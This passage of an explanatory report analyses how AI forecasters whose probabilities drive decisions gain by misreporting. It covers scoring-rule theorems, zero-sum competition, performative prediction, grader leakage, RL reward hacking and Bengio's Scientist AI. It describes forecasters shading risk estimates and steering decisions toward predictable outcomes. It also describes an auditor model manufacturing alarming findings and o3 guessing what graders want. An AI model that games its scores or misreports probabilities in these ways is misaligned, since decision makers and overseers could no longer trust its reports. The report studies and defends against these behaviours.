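The FDA's examples of these single recommendations include risk estimates, so the agency does not treat a probability as a separate, safer kind of output. Software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can escape enforcement, but the agency will regulate the same software if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Similarly, the agency leaves alone software that estimates the risk of dying within a year of a lung transplant, but not software that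 predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to prompt immediate treatment. This policy is looser than the 2022 guidance, which denied the exemption to any software that produced a risk score, according to the law firm McDermott in *FDA loosens the reins*.

The FDA's reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a suggestion from an automated system. This bias gets worse in emergencies, because people have no time to consider anything else. A council can spend months questioning a forecast of flooding over the next ten years, but a mayor who hears at ten in the evening that the river will probably top the embankment by midnight will treat the forecast as an order. A ban on recommendations therefore protects the decision maker's judgment least in emergencies.

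### When people ignore or misread the number

Withholding recommendations also has a drawback, because people misunderstand probabilities. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant. Many thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. It means that rain follows about three in ten such forecasts. Residents could similarly think an 8% chance of a flood means that 8% of the valley will be under water. An adviser can prevent some of this confusion by saying that the river tops the embankment in about 8 of every 100 weeks like this one, but residents would still have to judge whether that risk is high enough to act on.

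People who understand a forecast may still do nothing with it, as forecasters outside government have complained. Liu and colleagues describe a Wisconsin system that warns schools which pupils may drop out. An observational study suggested that the system did little or nothing for those pupils. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The university supplied advising as well as data, so the trial doesn't isolate the value of a recommendation, but a prediction probably does more good when someone is responsible for acting on it.

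Decision makers may ignore recommendations too. In another trial that Liu and colleagues cite, researchers randomly gave some caseworkers a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. A widely used hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, raised alerts for 18% of all patients yet missed 67% of those with sepsis. Staff who work with such an inaccurate system have good reason to start ignoring it, even if its instructions are clear.

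Whether stronger influence is good depends on who is more often right. Suppose a mayor left alone chooses correctly 70% of the time. She follows a recommendation 80% of the time and lets a bare forecast settle the matter 30% of the time, and otherwise relies on her own judgment:

| | Adviser is right 90% of the time | Adviser is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor gets a recommendation | 86% correct | 54% correct |
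| Mayor gets only a forecast | 76% correct | 64% correct |

Withholding the recommendation helps only if the adviser's judgment is worse than the mayor's. A good AI forecaster's judgment about the river probably isn't worse, but the right action also depends on what the town values, which the mayor knows better. And if a thousand towns consult the same model, they will all get its bad advice at the same time. The calculation also assumes that the mayor can't tell good advice from bad. If she can, as the clinicians perhaps could, then with a bare forecast she loses less of the benefit of good advice and is better protected from bad advice.

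If a town writes its own table in advance, as a county can with its framework for release, it can get a clear instruction without adopting the adviser's values. The software would then report "12%, which is above your threshold of 10%, so your rule is to evacuate". A mayor who might have dismissed 12% as small would take the action that fits the town's values. But the number would determine the decision, as SCHUFA's did, so residents need an explanation of how the forecaster reached the number and a person with the authority to overrule the result. That person won't have time to examine the forecast at ten in the evening, so the town has to test the forecaster before the river rises.

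## Scoring a forecaster whose forecast decides the action

When a town turns forecasts into actions by a fixed rule, even a forecaster who wants only a good accuracy score can gain by misleading the town. The advisers in earlier examples shaded their estimates for other reasons: they wanted an evacuation or a share of the bus company's profits.

In the valley, honest conditional forecasts (8% if nobody acts, 3% with sandbags, close to zero with an evacuation) lead the town to lay sandbags. The forecaster's expected Brier score is then 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.029. If the town evacuated, the expected score would be close to zero, which is better, because the forecaster could be almost sure there would be no loss. So the forecaster reports 11% for doing nothing and 8% for sandbags. Both options now appear to have an expected cost of 1.1 million, so the town evacuates for 1 million. That is 400,000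 more than the true expected cost of using sandbags, but the forecaster's record looks perfect because the town scores only the forecast for the action it took.

Raising the penalty for inaccuracy increases the incentive to lie. With a penalty of 100,000 per Brier point, the forecaster gains about 2,900 by lying, and with a penalty ten times as large, it gains about 29,000. Forbidding recommendations doesn't help, since the forecaster made none. Recording the forecast before anyone asks for advice doesn't help either, because the town acts on the recorded figures.

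A proper scoring rule no longer guarantees honesty when the forecast decides the action, because the forecast then affects the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring assumes forecasts can't affect outcomes, and that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

### The impossibility theorem

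The standard example comes from *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010), and *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) restates it. A decision maker can take action 1, which has a 0.5 chance of a good outcome, or action 2, which has a 0.25 chance. Only the forecaster knows these figures. The decision maker takes whichever action has the better forecast, then pays the forecaster by the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Like the Brier score, the log score is a proper scoring rule, but higher is better. A perfect forecast scores zero.

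| Report for actions 1 and 2 | Action taken | Chance of the good outcome | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 (honest) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.562 |

The forecaster gets a better score by understating the chance of the good outcome under action 1, even though doing so halves the actual chance of that outcome. Its forecast for action 2 is honest, so checking that forecast against events would not reveal the understatement.

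Othman and Sandholm proved that no better formula can solve this problem under three conditions:

- a single forecaster supplies all the forecasts
- the decision maker always takes the action whose forecast it likes best
- the scoring rule is symmetric, which means that swapping the names of the outcomes would not change the scores

Under these conditions, no scoring rule can guarantee both that the decision maker takes the action it would choose if it knew the truth and that the forecaster does best by being honest about that action.

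A symmetric scoring rule does not depend on which outcome is good. A forecaster gets the same score for correctly predicting that a dam is certain to fail as for correctly predicting that it is certain to hold, and a lower expected score when the dam could do either. A forecaster who can influence the choice will therefore prefer a certain disaster to an even chance of success.

A forecaster may favor an action because she can improve on earlier forecasts of it, as well as because its outcome is predictable. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The company pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. Before the last expert reports, the forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. She agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance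 is only 1/3. If she says so, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she instead reports solar truthfully but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and pays her for correcting the solar forecast. Her expected payment is 2/9 on a version of the Brier score.

The theorem doesn't apply to events that the decision can't change. Evacuating doesn't affect whether the river tops the embankment, so the town can score the forecast for doing nothing whether or not anyone has left. But if nobody lays sandbags, the town can't check the forecast of how well they would have worked. Where possible, the town should therefore pay the forecaster to predict the river's height and get its estimate of what sandbags do from someone else.

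### Sometimes taking the worse action

Chen and colleagues drop the condition that the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. In their scheme, every action must have some chance of being taken, and the decision maker divides the forecaster's score by the chance that the chosen action had.

If the decision maker takes the worse-looking action 10% of the time, that action's forecast counts ten times as much on the occasions when it counts at all. The chances then cancel out, and an honest forecaster expects

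$$0.9 \times \frac{-0.693}{0.9} + 0.1 \times \frac{-0.562}{0.1} = -1.255.$$

A forecaster that understates action 1 at 0.2 still makes the decision maker favour action 2, but it can no longer avoid being scored on action 1. Its expected total falls to −1.479, which is worse than it would get by reporting honestly. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know which question it will be, they neglect the others. They prepare evenly if the assistant might mark any question and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

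The drawback is that the decision maker must sometimes take the wrong action. With a 10% chance of action 2, the probability of the good outcome falls from 0.5 to 0.475. That loss may be acceptable when choosing between two investments, but a mayor can't leave people below a failing dam one time in ten to keep a forecaster honest. Chen and colleagues admit that a promise to sometimes take the wrong action may not be credible, and a forecaster who doesn't believe it has the same motive to mislead as before.

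Cutting the chance of taking action 2 to 1% reduces the loss to 0.0025, but the decision maker must then multiply action 2's scores by 100. An honest forecaster scores −139 on the rare occasion when the decision maker takes action 2 and gets the good outcome. Scores that vary this much would average out only over a great many decisions. Hudson makes the same objection for machine learning, where very small chances would require huge amounts of training data.

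Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested both ways of choosing on simulated agents that learned from their scores. The decision maker had to pick one of two urns and wanted one with mostly red balls. The agents got clues about the urns and took turns revising a shared forecast. When the decision maker chose at random and reweighted the scores, the agents quickly learned to report accurately. When it always chose the better-looking urn, the agents learned to manipulate the decision maker, but it often still chose surprisingly well. The theorem proves that forecasters have a motive to mislead, but it doesn't prove that this will always do much damage.

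### Paying off the adviser's interest

Choosing the action at random does not remove the incentive to skew the forecast for an adviser who also owns part of the bus company. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) covers this kind of adviser. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is too likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a kickback.

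Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster an amount that cancels her interest in the decision, and adding an ordinary proper score. If she would gain 10,000 from an evacuation, the town can pay her 10,000 whenever it doesn't evacuate, so both decisions are worth the same to her. If she believes the probability is 8%, even a small penalty for inaccuracy then makes 8% her best report.

The town has to know what the evacuation is worth to the adviser. If the true figure is 12,000, the adviser still gains 2,000 from an evacuation. With a penalty of 100,000 per Brier point, moving the forecast from 8% to 10.1% raises the expected penalty by only about 44, so the adviser still lies. Boutilier proves limits on how far an adviser will misreport when the decision maker's information is imperfect. The limits are tighter if the scoring rule penalizes errors most heavily near the decision maker's threshold,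 where a small lie is most likely to change the decision.

Boutilier's scheme is sensible for a consultant whose contracts are public. It is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody knows how much the model favours an evacuation or what would compensate it if people stayed. Boutilier also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event. Sending buses doesn't affect the rain, but laying sandbags can prevent a flood, so his scheme leaves Othman and Sandholm's problem unsolved.

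### Paying for results

A town could also give the adviser a stake in the outcome. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes a setup in which the expert recommends an action, the decision maker always takes it, and the expert is paid according to how things turn out. This drops the symmetry condition, because the payment depends on which outcomes are good.

They describe the payment as shares in the decision maker's project. In Othman and Sandholm's example, one share could pay 1 if the good outcome happens and nothing otherwise. The price starts at zero and rises steadily as the expert buys, reaching 0.5 at one full share. An expert who recommends action 1 buys until the price equals the chance of success, 0.5. The expert then holds one share, which cost 0.25 and is worth 0.5 on average, for an expected profit of 0.25. An expert who recommends action 2 would stop at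 half a share, for an expected profit of 0.0625. The expert therefore recommends action 1, and the decision maker can infer from the number of shares bought that its chance of success is 0.5.

Chen and colleagues also found that a decision maker who asks one expert for a recommendation can always follow it and never has to take a worse action. This counts against the forecast-only position when a town relies on a single adviser. The forecaster misleads the town because its score depends on accuracy rather than on the result, and a well-designed payment for recommendations removes that motive.

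But Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a scheme can reward the expert only for revealing how good the recommended action is on average, not for revealing anything else about the possible outcomes. The town might learn that sandbags have an expected total cost of 0.6 million, but not whether the risk is a 3% chance of losing 10 million or a 30% chance of losing 1 million. Emergency services would prepare very differently for these two risks.

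Adding a bonus for accurate probabilities brings back the original problem. An adviser who receives 1% of whatever the town saves would lose 4,000 by recommending an evacuation instead of sandbags. An accuracy penalty of 100,000 per Brier point would offset about 2,900 of that loss, too little to change the advice. A penalty of 200,000 would offset 5,800, and the adviser would recommend evacuation. Even the smaller penalty could change which plan the adviser recommends when two plans have similar costs.

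The town also has to state its values. It can wait and value only the outcome that occurs, but it still has to decide how much a resident's injury matters relative to a flooded shop. An adviser whose payment depends only on property damage will give advice that ignores the residents. Hudson adds that payment for results can fail if the outcome changes the decision maker's values or ability to report honestly. An AI adviser paid according to recorded losses would gain from a plan that keeps the damage out of the records.

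If the town consults several experts, it must also stop any of them from betting against its success, because an expert who profits when the plan goes badly has a reason to recommend a bad plan.

### Two forecasters against each other

Hudson keeps the symmetric scoring rule and lets the decision maker always take its preferred action, but uses two or more forecasters. Each forecaster's payment is its own score minus its rival's:

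$$S_1 = s(p_1, o) - s(p_2, o).$$

Here *s* is any symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule, *o* is the outcome, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two forecasts for the action the decision maker took. With more than two forecasters, each is paid its own score minus the average of the others' scores. The payments always add up to zero, so one forecaster can gain only if another loses.

A forecaster that steers the decision maker toward a more predictable action improves its rival's score as much as its own, so it gains no advantage. Once the action is chosen, the forecaster can't change its rival's score and can beat it only by forecasting the action's outcome more accurately.

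In Othman and Sandholm's example, both forecasters score zero if both are honest. In Hudson's main version, the decision maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action. If one forecaster understates action 1 at 0.2 while the other honestly reports 0.5, the decision maker still takes action 1, and the liar's expected score is −0.223. If both report 0.2, the decision maker takes action 2 and both score zero, but the shared lie is unstable because either could gain 0.223 by telling the truth about action 1. Overstating an action also lowers a forecaster's expected score, because the decision maker then takes that action and the honest rival wins. With two forecasters and most ordinary preferences, averaging their forecasts also works.

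Hudson proves that when two competing forecasters both know the true probabilities, the decision maker takes its best action and gets honest forecasts for it. Among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. A developer therefore can't expect ordinary accuracy training to produce these honest forecasts, and has to set up the competition.

The forecasts for actions not taken can still be somewhat wrong, since nobody scores them. If the town wants those to be accurate too, it can choose at random among a few actions. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' scheme, the town can limit these to actions it would be willing to take if it knew the truth, so it never has to leave people below a failing dam.

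Competition could also help the town search a long list of plans, such as the valley's 12,288 combinations of sandbags and evacuations. Hudson shows that the town can divide the plans into two halves, ask both forecasters what will happen if it ends up choosing from each half, keep the half it prefers and repeat until one plan is left, which takes 14 rounds. In a faster version, a forecaster predicts which plan the town will end up choosing, and the town makes a single comparison between that plan and all the others together. This prediction is very close to a recommendation, but the comparison gives the rivals a reason to expose a bad one.

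#### The toy experiment

Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined how likely each outcome was after each action. A simulated decision maker with random preferences favoured the actions that looked best. Hudson trained models to predict the outcomes and deliberately let the training reward them for influencing the decision maker's choice.

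Models trained with an ordinary score became the most accurate at predicting the outcome of the chosen action, because they had steered the decision maker toward predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. Models trained with zero-sum scores kept getting more accurate across all eight actions, and the decision maker's results kept improving too.

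A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson produced two different forecasts from one model by randomly switching off parts of it, and scored them against each other. This removed the manipulation faster and more completely than no longer rewarding the model for its influence. The results held up when Hudson used the Brier score, more than two forecasters, or an average of the forecasts. But the setting was a tiny world with known probabilities, and Hudson says the method still needs testing in more complex environments with real data.

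#### When one forecaster knows more

The proof assumes that the forecasters share the same information. If they don't, a better-informed forecaster can gain by steering the decision toward whatever its rival understands least, as the solar expert did.

For example, both forecasters might know that action 1 has a 50% chance of success. Only the first has studied action 3 and knows its chance is 45%, while the second thinks it is 10%. If both report what they believe, the decision maker takes action 1 and both get zero. But if the first reports 51% for action 3, the decision maker takes action 3, and the chance of success falls from 50% to 45%. The first then expects to beat its rival by about 0.40 on the log score.

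Hudson thinks this matters less when both forecasts come from the same model, and notes that the experiments with two differing forecasts produced no dishonesty. But those experiments are a weak test of the problem, because switching off random parts of a model doesn't make either forecast consistently better informed.

Using two copies of the same model has its own drawback, because training may have given both the same preference about the action. If both favor evacuation, they can overstate the flood risk by the same amount and still score zero, as they would if both were honest. Either could score higher with a more accurate forecast, but only by giving up the evacuation. Zero-sum scoring removes the incentive that the score itself creates, but it does much less about a preference that the forecasters share.

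### Forecasts that change what they predict

A public forecast can affect events even if no official acts on it. For example, inflation forecasts change how people spend, which changes inflation. Making a prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts is called *performative prediction*.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a prediction a *fixed point* if it matches what the expert believes after the prediction has come out. In the valley, residents might lay more sandbags the higher the published risk, so that the chance of the loss is

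$$12\% - \tfrac{1}{2}r$$

when the forecast is *r*. A forecast of 8% makes the chance 8%, so 8% is the fixed point. Its expected Brier score is 0.074. But a forecaster who reports 18.5% frightens residents into laying so many sandbags that the chance falls to 2.75%, and the expected score improves to 0.052. The forecast is almost 16 points too high, and it is still the best one for the forecaster's score. The residents are safer this time, but they have done more work than the risk justified, and they have a reason to ignore the next warning.

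Insisting on fixed points isn't always enough, because there can be more than one. Suppose that if a forecaster gives a bank a 10% chance of failing, savers stay calm and the chance is 10%. If the forecaster says 99%, savers rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 99%. Both forecasts are honest once published, but the first has an expected Brier score of 0.09 and the second about 0.01, where lower is better. A forecaster trying to get the best score would therefore say 99%, and the bank would almost certainly fail. Hudson writes that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one," which is a more extreme example of why pushing the world toward predictable outcomes is dangerous.

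Oesterheld and colleagues show that the report with the best expected score generally differs from the expert's belief, and they prove limits on how large the difference can be. For yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's influence is limited, they also show that a scoring rule can bring the best report as close as anyone likes to a fixed point. The rule has to make misreporting very expensive compared with the benefit of a more predictable event. In the valley, one such rule would pay

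$$e^{100r}(1 + 100(1-r))$$

if the loss happens and

$$e^{100r}(1 - 100r)$$

if it doesn't. The best report is then about 7.7%, which makes the chance about 8.2%. Replacing 100 with a larger number would bring the two closer together. But the stakes multiply by about 2.7 for every extra point in the forecast, so no town could afford to pay for high forecasts on the same scale as low ones.

No scoring rule can achieve this in general for more than two outcomes. This is a serious limit, because even a forecast that distinguishes only dry streets, wet cellars and deep water has three. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown that strictly proper rules can reward experts for manipulating events. Chan designed a simple class of rules that avoids this problem for yes-or-no predictions, in a model that also includes audits.

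Conditional forecasts can help, because a forecast of what will happen if residents lay 5,000 sandbags doesn't depend on how many they decide to lay. Hudson warns that the actions have to be specific enough. If a professor asks how much she will enjoy each nearby restaurant without saying what she will order, the forecaster can still influence her order. A prediction that she won't enjoy a restaurant may lead her to order something cheap there, which would make the prediction come true. And once someone uses the conditional forecasts to choose between actions, the forecaster has the motive that Othman and Sandholm identified.

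### Keeping advice out of its own grade

Every scheme so far assumes that somebody can see what happened and that the adviser can't influence the record. Those assumptions are reasonable when the question is whether water came over an embankment. They are much less reasonable when the town wants to know whether an evacuation plan was good, because somebody has to judge the plan and may read the adviser's own account of it first.

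*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) describes a company that wants to move a computer system and invites proposals. The company could use one language model to read them, choose a provider, decide whether the work succeeded and set the payment. A persuasive proposal could then win the contract and also bias the model's judgment of whether the work succeeded. Della Penna proposes letting the advice influence the decision but not the label used to grade the advice. That label would come from hidden tests, later audits or other evidence that the provider didn't write.

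Some influence usually leaks through, and Della Penna calculates how much a payment scheme can tolerate. Honest advice remains the adviser's best choice if

$$m > D + 2L\varepsilon.$$

- *m* is the honest margin, the amount of expected pay that the adviser would lose by lying if its report had no effect on the grading. It has to be the margin for the cheapest lie available.
- *D* is the most the adviser could gain outside the payment scheme by changing the decision, such as a share of the bus company's profits.
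- *L* is how much the payment can vary with the grade.
- *ε* is the leakage, the furthest that the actual grading can move the probability of any grade away from what an independent grader would give.

The leakage counts twice because a grader's error can lower an honest adviser's score by up to *Lε* and raise a liar's score by up to *Lε*. Della Penna shows that both can happen at once, so no smaller allowance would be safe in every case.

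With a penalty of 100,000 per Brier point, *L* is 100,000, and reporting 12% instead of 8% raises the adviser's expected penalty by 160. Even if the adviser has no outside interest, the guarantee against that lie fails once *ε* reaches 0.0008, or 0.08 percentage points. For the smaller lie of reporting 10.1%, it fails at about 0.02 points. With AI judges, *ε* may be far larger, given how often a false expert note reversed their correct verdicts in Brown and colleagues' experiments. If a proposal could sway its grader that easily, an accuracy payment would be almost meaningless.

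Higher pay can outweigh an adviser's outside interest but can't fix the leakage, because *m* and *L* grow together while *D* stays the same. Without leakage, a penalty of 6.25 million per Brier point outweighs a private gain of 10,000 from reporting 12%. With leakage of 0.04 points, the penalty has to be 12.5 million. With leakage of 0.08 points, no penalty is large enough, and a higher one may only increase the reward for fooling the grader.

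So the town has to reduce the leakage. It can have an independent grader settle a random half of the cases, which halves *ε*, provided the adviser can't predict or influence which half. It can also keep the adviser's report away from the grader. Separate prompts for the decision and the grading aren't enough if the grading prompt includes a summary the adviser wrote. Tests can reveal that a grader leaks but can't prove that leakage is below a tiny amount, so Della Penna recommends designing the system to guarantee a limit, for example by adding random noise to the grades.

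When no outcome settles the question, the town can pay each adviser for agreeing with the majority of the others. Della Penna compares this with paying all the advisers according to the decision they jointly produce. In a model with 51 independent advisers on each question, each right 70% of the time, an adviser who lies under joint payment risks at most 0.14% of the range of possible pay, because one report rarely changes the decision. Under majority-based payment, lying costs about 40% of the range. But majority-based payment requires the advisers' errors to be independent. Fifty-one copies of one language model would probably make many of the same mistakes, and it would reward them for agreeing.

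Othman and Sandholm's theorem still applies under Della Penna's condition. If the town always follows the advice and sees only the result of the action it took, the advice still determines which forecast is graded, even if the grader is perfectly independent. The honest margin *m* has to come from one of the other schemes, such as random choice or competing forecasters. Separating the grading only preserves that margin. It doesn't ensure that the independent grader is right, or stop one company from entering several advisers that vouch for one another.

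Della Penna proposes four experiments but reports no results. One would gradually show a grader more of the adviser's report and measure how quickly the reward for honesty shrinks. The condition also describes only which report would earn the highest reward, and a language model may not find or choose that report.

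## Training a model to keep its preferences out of its probabilities

A language model picks up habits in training rather than working out its best reply to a scoring rule. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely. The habits it picks up depend on exactly what the grader scores.

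### One mark for the whole answer

Suppose a developer trains a flood adviser by giving each answer a single score. The grader gives 1 point if the advice fits the forecast under the town's 10% rule, and half a point if the advice is cautious. Nobody knows yet whether the river will flood, so the score doesn't include the forecast's accuracy. The evidence supports an 8% chance of flooding.

| Answer | Points for fit | Points for caution | Mark |
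|---|---|---|---|
| "8%, so stay" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "8%, but evacuate" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "12%, so evacuate" | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Training will favour the false forecast, even though the marking was meant to reward only coherent, careful advice. Adding accuracy to the mark barely helps, because reporting 12% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0016. Accuracy would have to count more than 300 times as heavily as everything else to outweigh a half-point advantage on the rest of the mark. For a report of 10.1%, it would have to count over 1,100 times as heavily.

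Rosu and Wang (2026) describe a similar problem in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a small Claude model as an auditor to look for hidden bad behaviour in other AI models. They first rewarded the auditor for how concerning its findings were, and then for results on models with a planted behaviour. Under these rewards, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better, but the auditor still needed practice on models with nothing wrong to keep false alarms rare. A flood adviser trained only on rivers that flooded would also raise too many false alarms.

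### Two rewards, and how they leak into each other

An alternative is to reward the forecast for accuracy, once the outcome is known, and the recommendation for its value to the town. But if the developer adds the two rewards together, the model can still gain by exaggerating its forecast. Suppose that each percentage point of exaggeration makes the recommendation look more convincing and raises its reward by 0.0008, on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined reward is then highest when the forecast is four points too high, because the Brier penalty grows slowly at first.

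To keep the rewards separate, the developer has to apply each one only to the words it concerns. The accuracy score should change how likely the model is to write "8%", and the advice score should change how likely it is to write "evacuate". The forecast also has to come before the advice, as in the separate-steps position.

The developer must then decide how to measure the value of advice. The most direct measure is what the town eventually spends, which a false forecast can't improve by sounding convincing. But this measure is very noisy, since a town that wrongly stays put below a river with a 12% risk will still avoid a flood about seven times out of eight. A judge who reads the advice gives quicker feedback but can be swayed by the forecast printed above it. A developer who uses a judge should therefore hide the model's forecast from the judge and supply an independent estimate of the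 risk.

The reward for advice can still influence the forecast through the model's reasoning. Current models usually write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and if the forecast and the advice come from the same chain, the advice reward will shape both. The model may learn to dwell on warning signs because that produces well-argued recommendations. Its 12% forecast would then accurately reflect one-sided reasoning, much like the debaters' estimates. Using separate chains of thought for the forecast and the advice prevents this.

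A model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, are harder to separate because the same weights produce both the forecast and the recommendation. When training adjusts them to make the model more likely to recommend evacuation, it can also change the model's river forecasts. Training on accurate forecasts will push the estimate back toward accuracy, but only weakly when the error is a few percentage points.

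### Habits that spread without a reward

A habit can also spread without earning any reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Every action has a hidden quality, which alone determines its chance of earning a reward. Some actions also have a trait that tends to accompany quality, and training makes this trait more common even though it has no effect on the reward. If the most careful answers in a flood adviser's training also happen to be the most alarmist, rewarding care will make the adviser more alarmist.

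Developers may be able to predict this in advance. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics to predict how a behaviour will spread during reinforcement learning. The equation's two inputs, both measured before training begins, are how common the behaviour is and how much better it scores than the alternatives. With one constant fitted to a single training run, the same approach predicted the gains in reward across 318 runs fairly well (correlation 0.79). It also predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards.

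In the simplest version of such an equation, a steady advantage raises the log-odds of a behaviour (the logarithm of the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by the same amount with every batch of training. If they rise by 0.01 per batch, a model that shades 1% of its forecasts will shade half of them after about 460 batches. If it starts by shading one in 10,000, it will take about 920 batches. A low starting rate therefore delays the change surprisingly little, so a developer who wants to know whether a reward will corrupt the forecasts should check whether shaded answers score better than honest ones.

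The most worrying habit is working out what the grader wants and supplying it, as late versions of o3 did in experiments by Højmark and colleagues. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework that breaks down the pressures making a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

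Varied training favors guessing what the grader will reward over tricks that help with only one kind of task. If 10,000 training examples are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, the model can practice each such trick on 1,000 examples. If they are spread over 1,000 kinds, it can practice each trick on only ten. In both cases, it can practice guessing what the grader will reward on all 10,000. *Physics of RL*, a post describing a toy model, reaches the same conclusion and adds that reward-seeking can win even when it is very rare at the start, if the training is varied enough.

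This gives some reason to train a forecaster on forecasting alone. A general assistant learns from graders who want working code, polite emails and sound advice, so it benefits from learning to guess what each grader wants. A model scored only against the outcomes of past events has no such wishes to guess, so it improves its score by forecasting more accurately. This is an inference from the framework, and nobody has tested it on forecasters.

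### Training on questions that have already resolved

The basic method of training a forecaster is to collect questions whose answers are now known, give the model only documents from before each answer came out, and have it write several forecasts for each question. The training program scores these against the outcome and adjusts the model so that it is more likely to produce the better ones.

A single outcome is a poor training signal. If a river has an 8% chance of flooding in a given week, a forecast of 4% scores better than one of 8% in the 92 weeks out of 100 without a flood. In the other eight weeks it scores worse, and the gap is about 16 times as large, so the honest forecast scores better over many questions.

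That balance is easy to upset by accident. Many training recipes rescale the scores for each question to have the same spread. With two forecasts per question, the better one then gets the same credit however small or large its lead. The 4% forecast wins 92 times and loses eight, so training pushes the model toward saying that floods never happen. A town might mistake the result for a reluctance to evacuate, when it comes from a mathematical error in training.

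#### Why old questions are better than live ones

A model trained on past events cannot change them, so it can score well only by predicting them correctly. This is not true of live forecasts, because people may act on them and change the outcome. The developer of the valley's forecaster might keep whichever version scored best on live forecasts last season. If one version frightened towns into evacuating and so made their losses easier to predict, it would score better and be kept, even though nobody intended to reward manipulation.

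A model may have read the answers to old questions during its earlier training. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), three language models forecast 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. All three were right and more than 95% confident on 27% of the questions, which Spiro took as a sign that they probably knew the answers. Without those questions, GPT-4o's Brier score worsened from 0.183 to 0.242. Training on questions like these would reward a model for remembering instead of forecasting. Developers can avoid most of this problem by using only questions that resolved after the model's other training data ends, but that leaves them fewer questions.

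Resolved questions also show outcomes only for the actions people took, so training on them helps a model answer "Will the river flood?" much more than it helps the model forecast what would happen under each action a mayor could take.

### The Scientist AI proposal

Yoshua Bengio wants to go much further and train a forecaster that never acquires preferences. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) sets out the plan for this system, called Scientist AI. Its core is the Predictor, which takes a statement about the world, plus any conditions, and returns the probability that the statement is true.

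Bengio and colleagues blame hidden goals on two parts of ordinary training. Imitating human text teaches a model human drives, and learning from people's approval teaches it to steer their reactions. Either could distort a flood forecast, and the proposal has a separate remedy for each.

#### Claims and facts

The remedy for imitation is to relabel the training data. Most text is labelled as a *communication act*, a record that a particular source said something on a particular date. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements are labelled as facts. For example, "the gauge read 4.2 metres at noon" is labelled as a fact, while "the valley will flood this week" becomes "the mayor said on Monday that the valley will flood this week".

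The model then has to explain why the mayor said it. One candidate explanation is always that the claim is true, and the designers force the model to assign it a probability. A component called the Explainer proposes other explanations, for example that the mayor has already paid for the buses. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the aim as learning from human text by explaining it rather than imitating it.

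How the model explains a statement can change its forecast a great deal. Suppose the chance of a flood was 8% before the mayor spoke. If she would announce a flood 90% of the time when one was coming and 10% of the time when one wasn't, her statement raises the probability to about 44%. If she has buses to justify and would announce a flood 60% of the time even when none was coming, the probability rises only to 11.5%. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio gives the example that hearing many people say the Earth is flat shouldn't convince the model, because the psychology of the group explains their statements better than a flat Earth does.

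When the town later asks about the flood, it uses the wording reserved for facts, so it is asking whether the flood will happen rather than what a hydrologist would say. The labelling also keeps recommendations from being labelled as facts. "Red is the best color" expresses a preference, so it can enter the data only as something a person said. The same presumably applies to "The town should evacuate." The Predictor could estimate how likely the council is to agree with that statement, but Bengio and colleagues do not promise that it would converge on moral truth.

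#### A target that nobody can bargain with

The Predictor's training target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a starting set of beliefs and a fixed body of evidence:

$$P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n).$$

Here *D*ₙ is the labelled dataset of *n* observations. *P*₀ is the prior, which assigns probabilities to a vast range of possible causal models of the world and gives more weight to those with short descriptions. Together, the data and the prior determine a single posterior probability for any statement, regardless of anyone's preferences.

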